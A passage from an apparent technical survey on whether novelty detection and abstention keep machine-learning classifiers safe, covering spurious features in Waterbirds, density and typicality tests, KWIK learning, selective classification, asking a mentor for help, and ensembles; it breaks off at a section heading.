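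This also happens with real images. Glow is a neural network that computes the density of an image. After being trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things such as frogs, ships and trucks, it assigned a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images. A density test based on Glow would accept the house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues propose a typicality test instead. It compares −ln p(x) with its average over the training data and flags an input when the two differ by more than some ε in either direction. In the example with 1,002 coordinates, a test that accepts 95% of all inputs flags about 5.2% of the minority, hardly more than the 5% that random flagging would catch. About half of the inputs it flags have unusually high density, and minority inputs are rarer there than elsewhere. Nalisnick and colleagues also show that the test can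 fail when every typical input of the other distribution is also typical under the model. A minority group comes close to this case because it is part of the distribution that the model describes.

Their test also works on batches, by averaging −ln p over many inputs. If the minority's share rose from 5% to 50%, the average in the example would rise by about 1.3, while the sampling error of an average over 5,000 inputs is about 0.3. Testing a large batch could therefore reveal a change in the mix, but not which inputs to withhold. For single inputs, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) stated that nobody had yet applied typicality successfully to distributions in general. Li and colleagues add that different definitions of typicality can lead to very different detection behaviour, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

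### Whether minority examples count as atypical

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents an opposing view. It calls minority examples "atypical examples by definition" because each shares its spurious attribute with a majority group but has a different label. In a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, switching off up to three channels with the largest gradients for each group changed accuracy on minority training pictures by as much as 12 percentage points, and on majority pictures by at most 2.2. The paper concludes that the network memorises minority examples in a small number of channels.

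This seems right about the network, but the definition applies to a picture together with its label, and a novelty test receives only the picture. Whether the test flags a waterbird on land as novel depends on how it represents pictures and on its threshold, as the Waterbirds counts show.

If a test reduces each picture to the type of bird and the type of background, a threshold that accepts 95% of the pictures flags almost exactly the two minority groups, so You et al. are right on this representation. If the threshold has to accept 99%, the test can flag at most 1% of the pictures, so it can't flag even the waterbirds on land as a whole, which make up 1.2%.

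If the test instead uses only the background, a waterbird on land is one of 3,554 land pictures, which make up 74% of the training set, so no sensible threshold flags it. The Gaussian example suggests that a test using density over raw pixels would flag waterbirds on land only slightly more often than ordinary pictures.

Research on fairness in outlier detection partly supports the opposing view, mostly for data with few features. *FairOD* (2020) warns that ordinary outlier detection can unjustly flag members of societal minorities. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, tested this on two simulated groups of 1,000 people each. Each person had 15 features, of which five were associated with the group, five with true risk and five with neither. The researchers then distorted the data in four ways, including by removing up to 80% of one group. All four detectors they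 tried treated the groups unequally under some distortion, but the distortions that had the most effect differed between detectors.

With 15 independent features of unit variance, ordinary variation in log-density has a standard deviation of only about 2.7, so a difference in group size can still be noticeable. Ding and colleagues trace the unequal treatment to a mismatch between a detector's assumptions and the data. One of their detectors, Local Outlier Factor, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, so a small group whose members lie close together may not stand out.

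### When the features leave out the bird

Most modern novelty tests work on the features φ(x) of a trained network, because these discard much of the irrelevant variation in the pixels. This helps with the problem in the Gaussian example, but any test that uses only those features gives the same score to two inputs that share them. For example, a network that relies only on the background could give a gull in a forest the same features as a sparrow in that forest. A density over those features would then score both images the same, however well it was fitted.

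Li and colleagues argue that training doesn't push a network to learn distinctions that its task doesn't require. They trained an image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance barely separated dogs from the training classes, with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a random foreign input gets a more foreign score than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. A spurious feature can also make a distinction unnecessary. If the background predicts the label well enough, training puts less pressure on the network to represent the bird. The network may still learn something about the bird, as the Waterbirds network that fitted every training picture did.

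When both features are preserved, a test of their joint density can detect minority-cluster inputs that the plain density test misses because of noise from irrelevant coordinates. In the Gaussian example, let q(x) be the density the inputs would have if the core and spurious features were independent, so that each cluster held 25%. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is 0.475/0.25 = 1.9 in the majority clusters and 0.025/0.25 = 0.1 in the minority clusters. The irrelevant coordinates contribute the same factor to p and q and cancel, so the test works as well with 1,000 of them as with none. A group-wise test, which assigns an input to a cluster and then looks up how common that cluster is, works equally well here. But both tests require someone to know which features to pair. Someone who already suspects that the background is a spurious feature can usually do something more direct, such as collecting pictures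 of gulls in forests.

Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues (2024), in *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection*, come closest to directly measuring detector scores on minority groups. They trained a network to rely on the spurious feature, using a loss that gives more weight to examples the network already classifies with confidence. They then used the network's features to fit a separate detector for each class, a one-class support vector machine that draws a boundary around the bulk of the data. On the Waterbirds training set, the detector identified minority pictures with an F1 score of 0.70. F1 combines the share of flagged pictures that belong to the minority with the share of the minority that gets flagged. Flagging every picture would score about 0.10. *Just Train Twice*, which uses an early network's errors to guess which pictures are in the minority, scored 0.42.

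So a density-like test can find many minority examples, even in the features of a biased network, because the label supplies the information that the features have lost. Among pictures labelled "waterbird", those with the features of a land scene stand out. They stand out much less when the classes are pooled, because pictures of landbirds on land surround them. Pastore and colleagues tried a single detector for all classes and used its flags to retrain the network. Accuracy on minority pictures in Waterbirds was 86.0%, compared with 89.4% with a separate detector for each class. On a set of faces in which age is correlated with gender, it was 59.7% instead of 68.3%, no better than the 60.1% of a network without any correction.

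A new input comes without a label. The system could use the predicted class instead, but that may fail in the cases that matter. If the network classifies a gull in a forest as a landbird, a class-wise detector compares the gull with landbirds, most of which are also on land, so the gull may well look ordinary. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) has the same limitation. It proves, for a simple data model, that samples far from their class average belong to the minority when the spurious feature is strong enough, but computing that distance requires the true class.

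Pastore and colleagues also note that a network soon memorises the minority pictures under ordinary training, after which the difference in features disappears. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, finds a signal that remains after memorisation. He applied a fixed perturbation to each training picture and checked whether the network's prediction changed. Predictions for minority pictures flipped far more often, which he attributes to the network fitting them one at a time while fitting majority pictures with a shared rule. Rebalancing the training with the pictures found in this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels.

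Kumar's method is a way to repair training. It probably works less well as a filter on new inputs, because the fragility comes from memorisation and the network has not memorised a gull it has never seen. If the network classifies the new picture by the shared background rule, its wrong answer may be stable.

### Foreign images with a familiar background

Most experiments on spurious features and novelty tests use foreign images, not minority groups. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) did the early systematic study, *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a separate ResNet-18, a smaller image network, on each of three versions of Waterbirds, in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training pictures. They used land and water scenes without birds as the foreign images, and scored each image by its energy, a number computed from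 the network's outputs.

FPR95 for the empty scenes was 59.9% when the background carried no information about the bird, 74.2% at a correlation of 0.7, and 74.4% at 0.9. These are averages over four runs, and the rise is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of about 12 points. Nearly all of it happens before 0.7. Detection also got worse for images unrelated to birds or landscapes, with FPR95 for house numbers rising from 15.3% to 43.9%. Inputs that share the spurious feature remained the hardest to detect.

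This may be because the network relied on the background. It labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes "landbird". Ming and colleagues prove that, in a simple Gaussian model, the confidence of a classifier that gives some weight to the background grows with the strength of the background signal. Some inputs therefore get arbitrarily high confidence even though their object contributes nothing. They found a similar gap in photographs of faces, using a network trained to tell grey hair from other hair on data where 82.9% of grey-haired people were men. FPR95 was 71.3% for bald men, who have no hair to classify, and between 5.6% and 18.9% for unrelated images.

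They also compared scores that use the network's outputs with scores that use its features. These are the FPR95 values on Waterbirds at a correlation of 0.7:

| Score | Computed from | Empty land and water scenes | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (the network's confidence) | outputs | 74.7% | 47.5% |
| ODIN | outputs | 77.3% | 34.1% |
| Energy | outputs | 74.2% | 37.4% |
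| Mahalanobis distance | features | 69.4% | 0.8% |
| Gram matrices | features | 58.3% | 0.7% |

Feature-based scores nearly solve the problem for unrelated images, but they still accept more than half of the empty scenes. On face photographs, the Gram matrix score accepted 81.2% of the images of bald men, more than the energy score did, so its advantage on Waterbirds doesn't hold on every dataset.

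The study bears on minority groups only indirectly. Its empty scenes belong to no training class, so the only right response is to decline to classify them, whereas a gull in a forest has a correct label. The study shows that a familiar background can make an image look ordinary to the test when the object is foreign, but it doesn't measure how many images of waterbirds on land the test accepts. This kind of evaluation counts those images as ordinary, so a good detector is supposed to accept them.

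The same holds for newer methods. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPROD, which represents each class by several average feature vectors, called prototypes. SPROD starts with one prototype per class and classifies each training picture by the nearest one. Within each class, it then makes separate prototypes for the correctly classified pictures and for each group mistaken for the same other class, assuming that such a group shares a spurious feature with that other class. Finally, it reassigns every picture to the nearest prototype of its own class and recomputes the averages. The novelty score of a new input is its distance to the nearest prototype.

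On bird-free scenes from Waterbirds, SPROD had an FPR95 of 4.7%, against 87.9% for softmax confidence. But plain nearest-neighbour distance reached 4.8% on the same features, so the main reason can't be SPROD's prototypes and is probably the features. Zohrabi and colleagues took these from a network trained on other pictures, without adapting it to Waterbirds. When they did adapt it, detection generally got worse, especially for feature-based methods, which fits the idea that training on correlated labels removes distinctions that novelty tests rely on. Detection can still fail with good features. For bald men in the photographs of faces, SPROD's FPR95 was 93.7%, barely better than flagging at random, and the other eleven methods did worse. Over five datasets, SPROD had the best average at 49.1%, followed by nearest-neighbour distance at 58.4%.

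A prototype for the minority group also makes minority inputs look less novel, because the distance to a prototype doesn't depend on how many training pictures it represents. In the two-dimensional Gaussian example, the density test flagged 50% of the minority, while a test with a centre for each of the four clusters flags 5%, the same as for the majority. This suits SPROD, which also classifies by the nearest prototype and so has a better chance of getting the minority right. But if an engineer used such a test to guard a separate classifier that still relied on the background, the test would let more of the classifier's errors through.

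### A perfect novelty detector would still miss errors

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers do not test whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based tests measure whether the input's features are far from those seen in training, and output-based tests measure whether the network is unsure which known label to assign. A cat-and-dog classifier can mistake an aeroplane's features for a cat's, and a classifier can be unsure about an ordinary photograph because it contains two objects. Detection improves only slowly as networks get larger. Even with the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, a classifier trained on both ordinary and foreign examples had an error of more than 5% on a hard set of foreign images.

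They don't think estimating p(x) directly solves the problem, because deciding whether x is foreign requires the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), which p(x) alone doesn't determine. In one test, they fitted a Gaussian density to the features of ordinary images, then steadily made it a worse description of those images. Its ability to detect foreign images improved as they did so.

Even a detector that could tell perfectly whether an input came from the training distribution would accept conflict inputs. A waterbird on land, for example, does come from the training distribution of Waterbirds. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) mixed ordinary test images with foreign ones, simulated a perfect detector, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. In 18 experiments with images from unknown classes, the median was below 93%, so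 in most of them more than 7% of all errors were ordinary images that the classifier got wrong. That share depends on the proportion of foreign images, which the experimenters chose. The existence of errors on ordinary images contradicts the strict form of the second premise of abstention-only safety, although these experiments don't show how much harm the errors would do.

Guérin and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by the errors it catches, whether or not the inputs are unlike the training data. They also suggest removing misclassified training examples before fitting the monitor, so that it doesn't learn to treat them as normal. For one detector, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without noticeably increasing false alarms. If a network has memorised its minority examples, however, this step removes none of them, because the network classifies them all correctly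 in training.

Work on automatic aircraft landing has taken up the recommendation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) repeats that novelty detection is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features that the network has been shown to rely on are missing. This could catch an image that looks valid but doesn't activate those features, though it would miss a gull in a forest if the network relies on the forest.

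Li and colleagues also object to ensembles, which are several models trained for the same task whose disagreement is treated as a sign of uncertainty. They argue that with enough ordinary data the models' answers should converge, even though foreign inputs still exist. This is a fair criticism of using ensembles to detect novelty. It is weaker for conflict inputs, where the question is whether the data settle the label, because more data of the same kind may not settle it.

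## What abstaining on novelty secures, and what abstaining on disagreement adds

The three premises of abstention-only safety imply its conclusion. If the novelty test flags an input, abstaining is safe by the third premise. If the test accepts the input, then the input is like the training data by the first premise, so the learned rule is safe on it by the second.

Suppose the test accepts a picture of a gull in a forest. The published Waterbirds data contain such pictures, so it is hard to reject the first premise by saying that the picture is unlike the training data and a better test would have flagged it. That objection is more plausible if the pairing never occurred in training, but an engineer can only check whether the test in use flags the picture. If "like the training data" just means "accepted by the test", the first premise is true by definition. The whole argument then depends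 on the second premise, which becomes the claim that the learned rule does no serious harm on any input the test accepts. That claim may still be true on conflict inputs, but the training data can't establish it.

A novelty test is still useful because it keeps the system from acting on many inputs that ordinary data never contain. Accuracy on held-back data is little evidence of how well the system would perform on those inputs.

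### Rare on average, and why that may not be enough

The best reply is that conflict inputs exist but do little harm. If the examples and all later inputs are independent draws from one distribution, every data-consistent rule errs on at most a small share ε of inputs, so it hardly matters which one training produces. In the earlier example with a million hypotheses and 10,000 examples, ε was 0.17%, so even a system with the wrong rule would make at most 17 errors per 10,000 decisions on average. At that error rate, a program that sorts holiday photographs seems to need no further protection, and abstaining on every disputed picture could waste more time than the errors do.

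The reply fails where a single error can be disastrous. Suppose every error is a disaster and the system will make a million decisions. To have a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, it needs an error rate below about 5 in 100 million. With the same million hypotheses, the bound then requires about 330 million labelled examples, or 330 per decision. The true error rate may be far below the bound, but a clean sample can't show this, because a rare group that is absent from n examples could still make up about 3/n of all inputs.

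Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) build this concern into the learner's objective in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the gap between the learner's performance and a human mentor's. The usual standard in learning theory is that average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. An error rate of 1/√T meets that standard but allows 100 errors in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 errors in a million. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead require total regret to go to zero.

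Taylor and colleagues apply a similar standard when they reject conformal prediction for their purposes. That method outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, and they object that even one error could be too many. They also doubt its assumption that inputs are drawn independently. If an army learns that a tank classifier is in use, it may disguise its tanks, so the inputs would depend on the classifier.

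### Knows what it knows

KWIK learning needs no assumption about where inputs come from. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines it with an adversary who chooses the true rule from a known class H and then chooses every input. For each input, the learner either answers or says "I don't know", and it sees the label only if it abstains. A run fails if any answer is off by more than a set tolerance, and the probability of failure must stay below some δ. The number of abstentions must also stay below a fixed bound.

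Their opening example shows how this differs from a novelty test. A traveller pays for each stretch of road, and the price is a weighted sum of three known properties. The weights are (1, 2, 0), but the traveller doesn't know them. After one trip along the middle of three routes, the traveller knows that a stretch with properties (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with properties (1, 0, 0) costs 1. The weights (1, 1, 1) also fit these prices. A learner that adopts them estimates 13 for the middle route and 14 for each of the other two, so it takes the middle route forever, although the top route costs only 12.

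A KWIK learner checks which prices the data determine. A stretch with properties (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2 under any weights that fit the data, because (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0). The price of a (0, 0, 1) stretch is undetermined, because its properties are not a linear combination of those observed. The traveller has seen neither kind of stretch before, but needs a label only for the second. One visit shows that it costs nothing, and the traveller can then work out the cheapest route.

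For a finite class without noise, the simplest KWIK method is enumeration:

1. Start with V = H, the set of all hypotheses.
2. For each new input x, compute h(x) for every h in V.
3. If all the values are equal, give that answer.
4. Otherwise abstain, obtain the true label, and delete every hypothesis in V that gave a different answer.

This method never errs and abstains at most |H| − 1 times. The true rule h* is in H by assumption, and step 4 never deletes it because the labels always match it. So whenever all hypotheses in V agree, they agree with h*, and the answer is right. Each time the method abstains, at least two hypotheses in V disagree, so at least one of them is wrong and step 4 deletes it. Since V starts with |H| members and always keeps h*, this can happen at most |H| − 1 times.

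Neither part depends on the distribution of the inputs, so the guarantee holds however that distribution changes. KWIK's definition permits adversarial inputs, although *Ambiguity Detection*, a proposal for classifiers that decline inputs far outside their training set, criticizes KWIK for assuming independent draws from a fixed distribution.

The bound on abstentions is small when the hypothesis class is small. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar with n regular customers, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the instigator and peacemaker are. With 20 customers there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs, so the owner needs at most 379 abstentions, even though more than a million groups could turn up. The bound can be exact. In the example with N cells, where each rival is wrong in only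 one cell, each abstention removes one rival, so an adversary who visits every cell forces N abstentions for N + 1 hypotheses.

Forbidding errors can require a very large number of abstentions. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when every variable on some unknown list is true. With n variables, a learner that may err can answer "no" when unsure and find the list after at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner, which may abstain but not err, may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. For 40 variables, that is about a million abstentions, compared with at most 41 mistakes. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies the cases in between, where a learner may abstain and also make some mistakes. That compromise suits cases where a few mistakes are tolerable, but it doesn't meet the standard of avoiding every disaster.

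### Perfect selective classification

KWIK keeps learning as it works. A system can also learn once, from a fixed training set, and then answer or abstain without further labels. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, ask how much such a system can answer if it must never err. Their rule picks any hypothesis from the version space V and uses it only on inputs where all of V agrees. It makes no errors for the same reason as enumeration. It abstains on exactly the disagreement region D(V), so

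coverage = 1 − P(D(V)).

El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other rule with guaranteed zero error has higher coverage. Suppose a competing rule answers on an input x where two hypotheses in V differ. At least one of them assigns x a different label from the rule's answer. If that hypothesis is the truth, the training labels are still the same, so the rule gives the same answer on x and is wrong. A rule guaranteed to make no errors, whichever hypothesis in H is true, must therefore abstain on x.

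It follows that if a novelty test accepts even one conflict input, a system that answers every input the test accepts cannot be guaranteed to make no errors. An engineer could give that guarantee only with a further reason to rule out one of the two hypotheses, such as a well-founded belief that training favours rules about birds.

For a finite class and m training examples, the coverage is at least

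1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the system answers at least 93% of inputs. With a million hypotheses, the same formula guarantees nothing until m exceeds about 693,000. The accuracy bound behind the reply above grows only with the logarithm of |H|, so 10,000 examples were plenty there. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the linear dependence is unavoidable for some classes and distributions.

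For some infinite classes, the coverage can be zero. In one example, the "yes" inputs lie on one arc in a plane and the "no" inputs on another, the two arcs bulge towards each other, and H contains all straight boundaries. A new point on either arc lies slightly beyond the line between its labelled neighbours, so some boundary can put it on the wrong side without misclassifying any training example. The boundaries that fit the training data therefore disagree on every new input, however large the training set. If the inputs instead come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters in a fixed number of dimensions, the share of inputs on which they disagree shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

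Listing the hypotheses is impossible in an infinite class, but for flat boundaries El-Yaniv and Wiener need only two checks. The system adds the new input to the training set with the label "yes" and tests whether a flat boundary can still separate the classes, then repeats the test with the label "no" instead. If both tests succeed, two consistent hypotheses disagree on the input, so the system abstains.

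The CAL active learner discussed earlier requests labels only inside this region. It still ends up with the same version space as a learner that has every label, because the labels it skips would not have eliminated any hypotheses (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014, *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*).

### Two rules on 10,000 inputs

The Gaussian example with 1,000 irrelevant coordinates allows a direct comparison. Suppose 10,000 new inputs arrive, 500 of them from the minority group. All the labelled examples come from the majority, so the core rule and the spurious rule both fit them. The density test, built on unlabelled inputs that include the minority at its usual 5%, flags 6.4% of the minority, as calculated earlier. The disagreement rule uses two hypotheses, the sign of the core feature and the sign of the spurious one. The table ignores the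 roughly 0.3% of inputs on which noise flips one of these signs.

| | Density test | Disagreement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | about 500 | 500 |
| Abstentions on the 500 disputed inputs | about 32 | 500 |
| Abstentions on undisputed inputs | about 468 | 0 |
| Errors if training produced the spurious rule | about 468 | 0 |
| Errors if training produced the core rule | 0 | 0 |

Both rules trigger requests for help equally often, but nearly all of the density test's requests fall on inputs where the two hypotheses agree. Lowering the test's tolerance doesn't fix this, because flagging 95% of the minority would also mean flagging about 93% of the majority. The test does slightly better when built only on the labelled majority examples, flagging about 16% of the minority (80 of 500).

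If the system keeps learning, the difference is much larger. A KWIK learner abstains on the first disputed input and receives its label, which eliminates the spurious rule. It then answers the other 9,999 inputs correctly. A novelty test that only adds the labelled input to its reference data would hardly change.

All of this requires both hypotheses to be in the set. If every hypothesis in it uses the spurious feature, the disagreement rule never abstains and makes 500 errors, which is slightly worse than the density test. In practice the set is usually a few trained networks, and it has to be tested by experiment whether any of them uses the core feature.

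### When the true rule is missing or a label is wrong

Both guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true rule is in H, and this assumption can fail unnoticed. Suppose H contains "waterbird if the picture shows water" and "waterbird if the picture shows no trees", but nothing about birds. Both rules label a gull in a forest "landbird", so the learner gives that wrong answer. Since it receives labels only when it abstains, it never gets the label that would expose the mistake, and it repeats the mistake on every similar picture. Li, Littman and Walsh acknowledge this limit in their definition, under which the cap on abstentions should hold even if the true rule is missing, but the answers need not be accurate. If the labels eliminate every hypothesis, an engineer finds out that the class was too narrow, but that can happen only after the hypotheses have disagreed somewhere.

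Random spot checks offer some protection. If a person checks a random 1% of answers, the first error they find will on average be the hundredth error made. That is acceptable when the errors are about bird pictures, but not when a single error could cause a disaster.

A wrong label can remove the true rule even if it was in the set from the start. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* proves this for a system that learns a person's preferences from comparisons between pairs of robot movements. A single false comparison permanently excludes the person's true preferences from the hypothesis space. If the bar owner needs all 379 labels and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the true pair of customers has about a 2% chance of surviving. The paper proposes assuming a maximum share of false labels in each batch and discarding hypotheses more cautiously. More wrong hypotheses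 then survive too, so the learner has to abstain more often.

Randomness in the answers also increases the number of abstentions. A KWIK learner predicting the chance that a biased coin lands heads would abstain once if it could observe that chance directly. If it sees only individual tosses, the method that Li, Littman and Walsh give needs (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) abstentions, or about 740 for an accuracy of ε = 0.05 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

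Li, Littman and Walsh left open how to extend KWIK to problems where the true rule is not among the hypotheses. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allow a nonzero approximation error instead of requiring some hypothesis to fit the world exactly. They find that learning can become substantially slower, even on simple problems. Taylor and colleagues write that for linear rules, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the original setting without noise, d dimensions need only d labels. If the number of labels doubled with each dimension, 30 dimensions would take about a billion labels instead of 30.

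A more modest aim is to do as well as the best available hypothesis. Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, show that a learner can do this if it may abstain on some inputs, and that the share it abstains on shrinks with more training data, at a rate that depends on the disagreement coefficient. Their exact method is computationally hard, so they use an approximation in practice. The guarantee is also less useful when the best hypothesis is itself wrong on the inputs that matter. If all the good hypotheses classify birds by the scenery, a learner that matches the best of them will still mislabel gulls in forests.

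### A richer class and a poorer set of questions

Enlarging the class to include a missing rule also enlarges the disagreement region. If H contains every flat boundary in the Gaussian example, it includes both the core rule and the spurious rule, so realizability holds. But in that example's 1,002 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any 1,003 points in general position, whatever their labels. With 1,000 labelled examples, each new input therefore passes both of El-Yaniv and Wiener's checks, and the system abstains on all 10,000 inputs, compared with 500 when H held only two hypotheses. Choosing a class small enough to leave some coverage requires an assumption about the true rule, and if that assumption is wrong, the class will again be missing that rule.

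Taylor and colleagues suggest that one might represent ambiguity with a single probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, instead of a list of hypotheses. Useful guarantees might then need only a "grain of truth", meaning that the distribution is a mixture that includes a good distribution. They leave open how to compute with such a distribution efficiently.

Even if the class contains the right rule, the learner may ask about the wrong thing, like the tank learner whose questions only adjust its brightness threshold. Suppose H contains one rule about tanks and a thousand brightness rules with slightly different thresholds. The |H| − 1 bound still holds, but it counts every threshold as a separate hypothesis and doesn't show how soon the important question comes up. A person would want the system to notice that the rules involve two ideas, tanks and brightness, and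 to ask which one was meant. That requires a way to group hypotheses by idea, which neither KWIK nor selective classification provides.

Learners that choose their own questions have a related problem. *Reliable prediction* warns that the most ambiguous question may be a "weird" one that teaches little, and mentions drawing questions only from a realistic model of what people ask. A KWIK learner avoids this problem because it asks only about inputs that have arrived.

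### Asking for help before an irreversible error

KWIK requires perfect answers but doesn't model the consequences of an action. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study a learner that acts in a world where some errors are permanent. They start from a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell beforehand which is which. No learner can do well here by trial and error, so theirs may ask a mentor, who shows it the right action before it has to act. Like the third premise of abstention-only safety, the model assumes that help arrives in time.

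In the 2024 paper, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in the worst case, a learner that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking at a constant rate or almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in ordinary settings where errors are recoverable, the learner can match the mentor more and more closely while the rate of questions falls towards zero. This assumption is again a form of realizability. Because the learner is judged against the mentor, it can also inherit the mentor's mistakes.

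The method in the 2025 paper resembles a novelty test but also uses labels. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action for the current situation. The system searches past cases in which the mentor chose that action, and asks for help if the nearest one is further away than a threshold. Suppose the algorithm proposes "landbird" for a gull in a forest, and the only similar past case is another gull in a forest, which the mentor labelled "waterbird". A plain distance test would accept the picture because a similar one exists. The system instead asks for help, because no similar picture has the label "landbird". The method therefore catches some conflict inputs that ordinary novelty tests miss.

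Plaut and colleagues prove that total regret goes to zero in a model where the only aim is to avoid catastrophe. They then show that average regret per step goes to zero for learners that also pursue reward. The guarantees become weak in high dimension. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps where the learner must ask a question falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 3% for n = 1, 53% for n = 10 and 93% for n = 100. At n = 10, it would take about 10⁴⁴ steps to bring the bound down to 1%. These are upper bounds, so a real learner might need far fewer questions.

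The proofs also assume local generalization. Under this assumption, replacing the mentor's action in situation s with the mentor's action from situation s′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between s and s′, for some constant L. Plaut and colleagues note that without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for quite simple classes of mentor behaviour. The assumption rules out the worst conflict inputs, which lie close to a known case whose answer would be disastrous if applied to them.

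Whether the assumption holds depends on how the system measures distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on X-rays, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm normally mean a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would violate the assumption, and they reply that a better encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. Similarly, a gull and a sparrow in one forest may be close in raw pixels but far apart in an encoding that represents the bird. The learner doesn't need the encoding, only the distance to the nearest relevant case, but that distance must still reflect the difference between a gull and a sparrow.

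## Do trained networks disagree where they should? Experiments with planted spurious features

A system that abstains when data-consistent hypotheses disagree needs the full set of those hypotheses, which nobody can list for a neural network. A network has millions of adjustable weights, and each training run returns one setting of them. The usual substitute is an ensemble, made by training the same network several times from different random starting weights. The guarantee behind selective classification doesn't hold for an ensemble, because it requires every consistent hypothesis to agree, and an ensemble contains only a few of them.

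For a gull in a forest, the substitute works if at least one member classifies by the bird and at least one by the background. If half of all training runs produced the bird rule, five members would all follow the same rule 6% of the time. If one run in a hundred produced it, all five would follow the background 95% of the time, and it would take about 300 members to have a 95% chance of including one that follows the bird. In most of the experiments below, researchers planted the spurious feature, so they knew which inputs the two rules would label differently and could check how the networks classified them.

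### Why separately trained networks make the same mistakes

Networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label, even when a more complicated one predicts it better, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests whether ensembles correct it. In one artificial dataset, a single cut along one coordinate roughly separates the two classes. The other coordinates predict the label more accurately, but the classes alternate along them in seven bands, so a network needs several cuts to use them. Every network relied on the first coordinate alone and got the same inputs wrong, so ensembles of three, five and ten members all had a test accuracy of 75%.

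Ensembles did improve accuracy on a second dataset, where several coordinates were equally simple and predictive. Different members presumably used different coordinates. So an ensemble may reveal disagreement between two equally simple rules but miss disagreement between a simple rule and a complicated one. Classifying by bird versus classifying by background seems to be an example of the second kind.

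Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove a version of this for a network with two layers. They treat each input as the sum of a core feature v_c, a spurious feature v_s and noise. Early in training, the contribution of each feature to the network's output grows in proportion to

core: ‖v_c‖² · n_c / n

spurious: ‖v_s‖² · (n_{c,s} − n_{c′,s}) / n

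Here ‖v‖ is the strength of a feature, n_c is the number of examples in class c, n_{c,s} is the number of those with the spurious feature, and n_{c′,s} is the number of examples in the other class with it.

The Waterbirds counts give a sense of scale, although real photographs don't meet the theorem's conditions. The bird's factor is 3,682, the number of landbirds, and the land background's is 3,498 − 56 = 3,442. The background therefore leads once its squared strength is 7% greater than the bird's. Without the 240 exceptions, the two factors are equal and the stronger feature always leads. Neither expression depends on the starting weights, and the theorem holds with high probability over random starts, so retraining from another start will usually favour the same feature.

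A second theorem covers a slightly later stage and uses each feature's ratio of noise to strength, written R_s for the spurious feature and R_c for the core feature. If the classes are balanced and the minority groups are small enough, the core feature contributes at most about √2 · R_s/R_c to the output on majority examples, whose labels are +1 and −1. If R_c is ten times R_s, this bound is about 0.14. This fits the earlier experiment in which Sagawa and colleagues made the core feature much noisier than the spurious one.

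Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, observed the same order of learning on Waterbirds itself. While a ResNet50 trained, they recorded its output for landbirds on land, using the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background levelled off much sooner than the output for the bird. A network may learn about birds later, but the members of an ensemble all start by learning the background.

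### Training heads to differ

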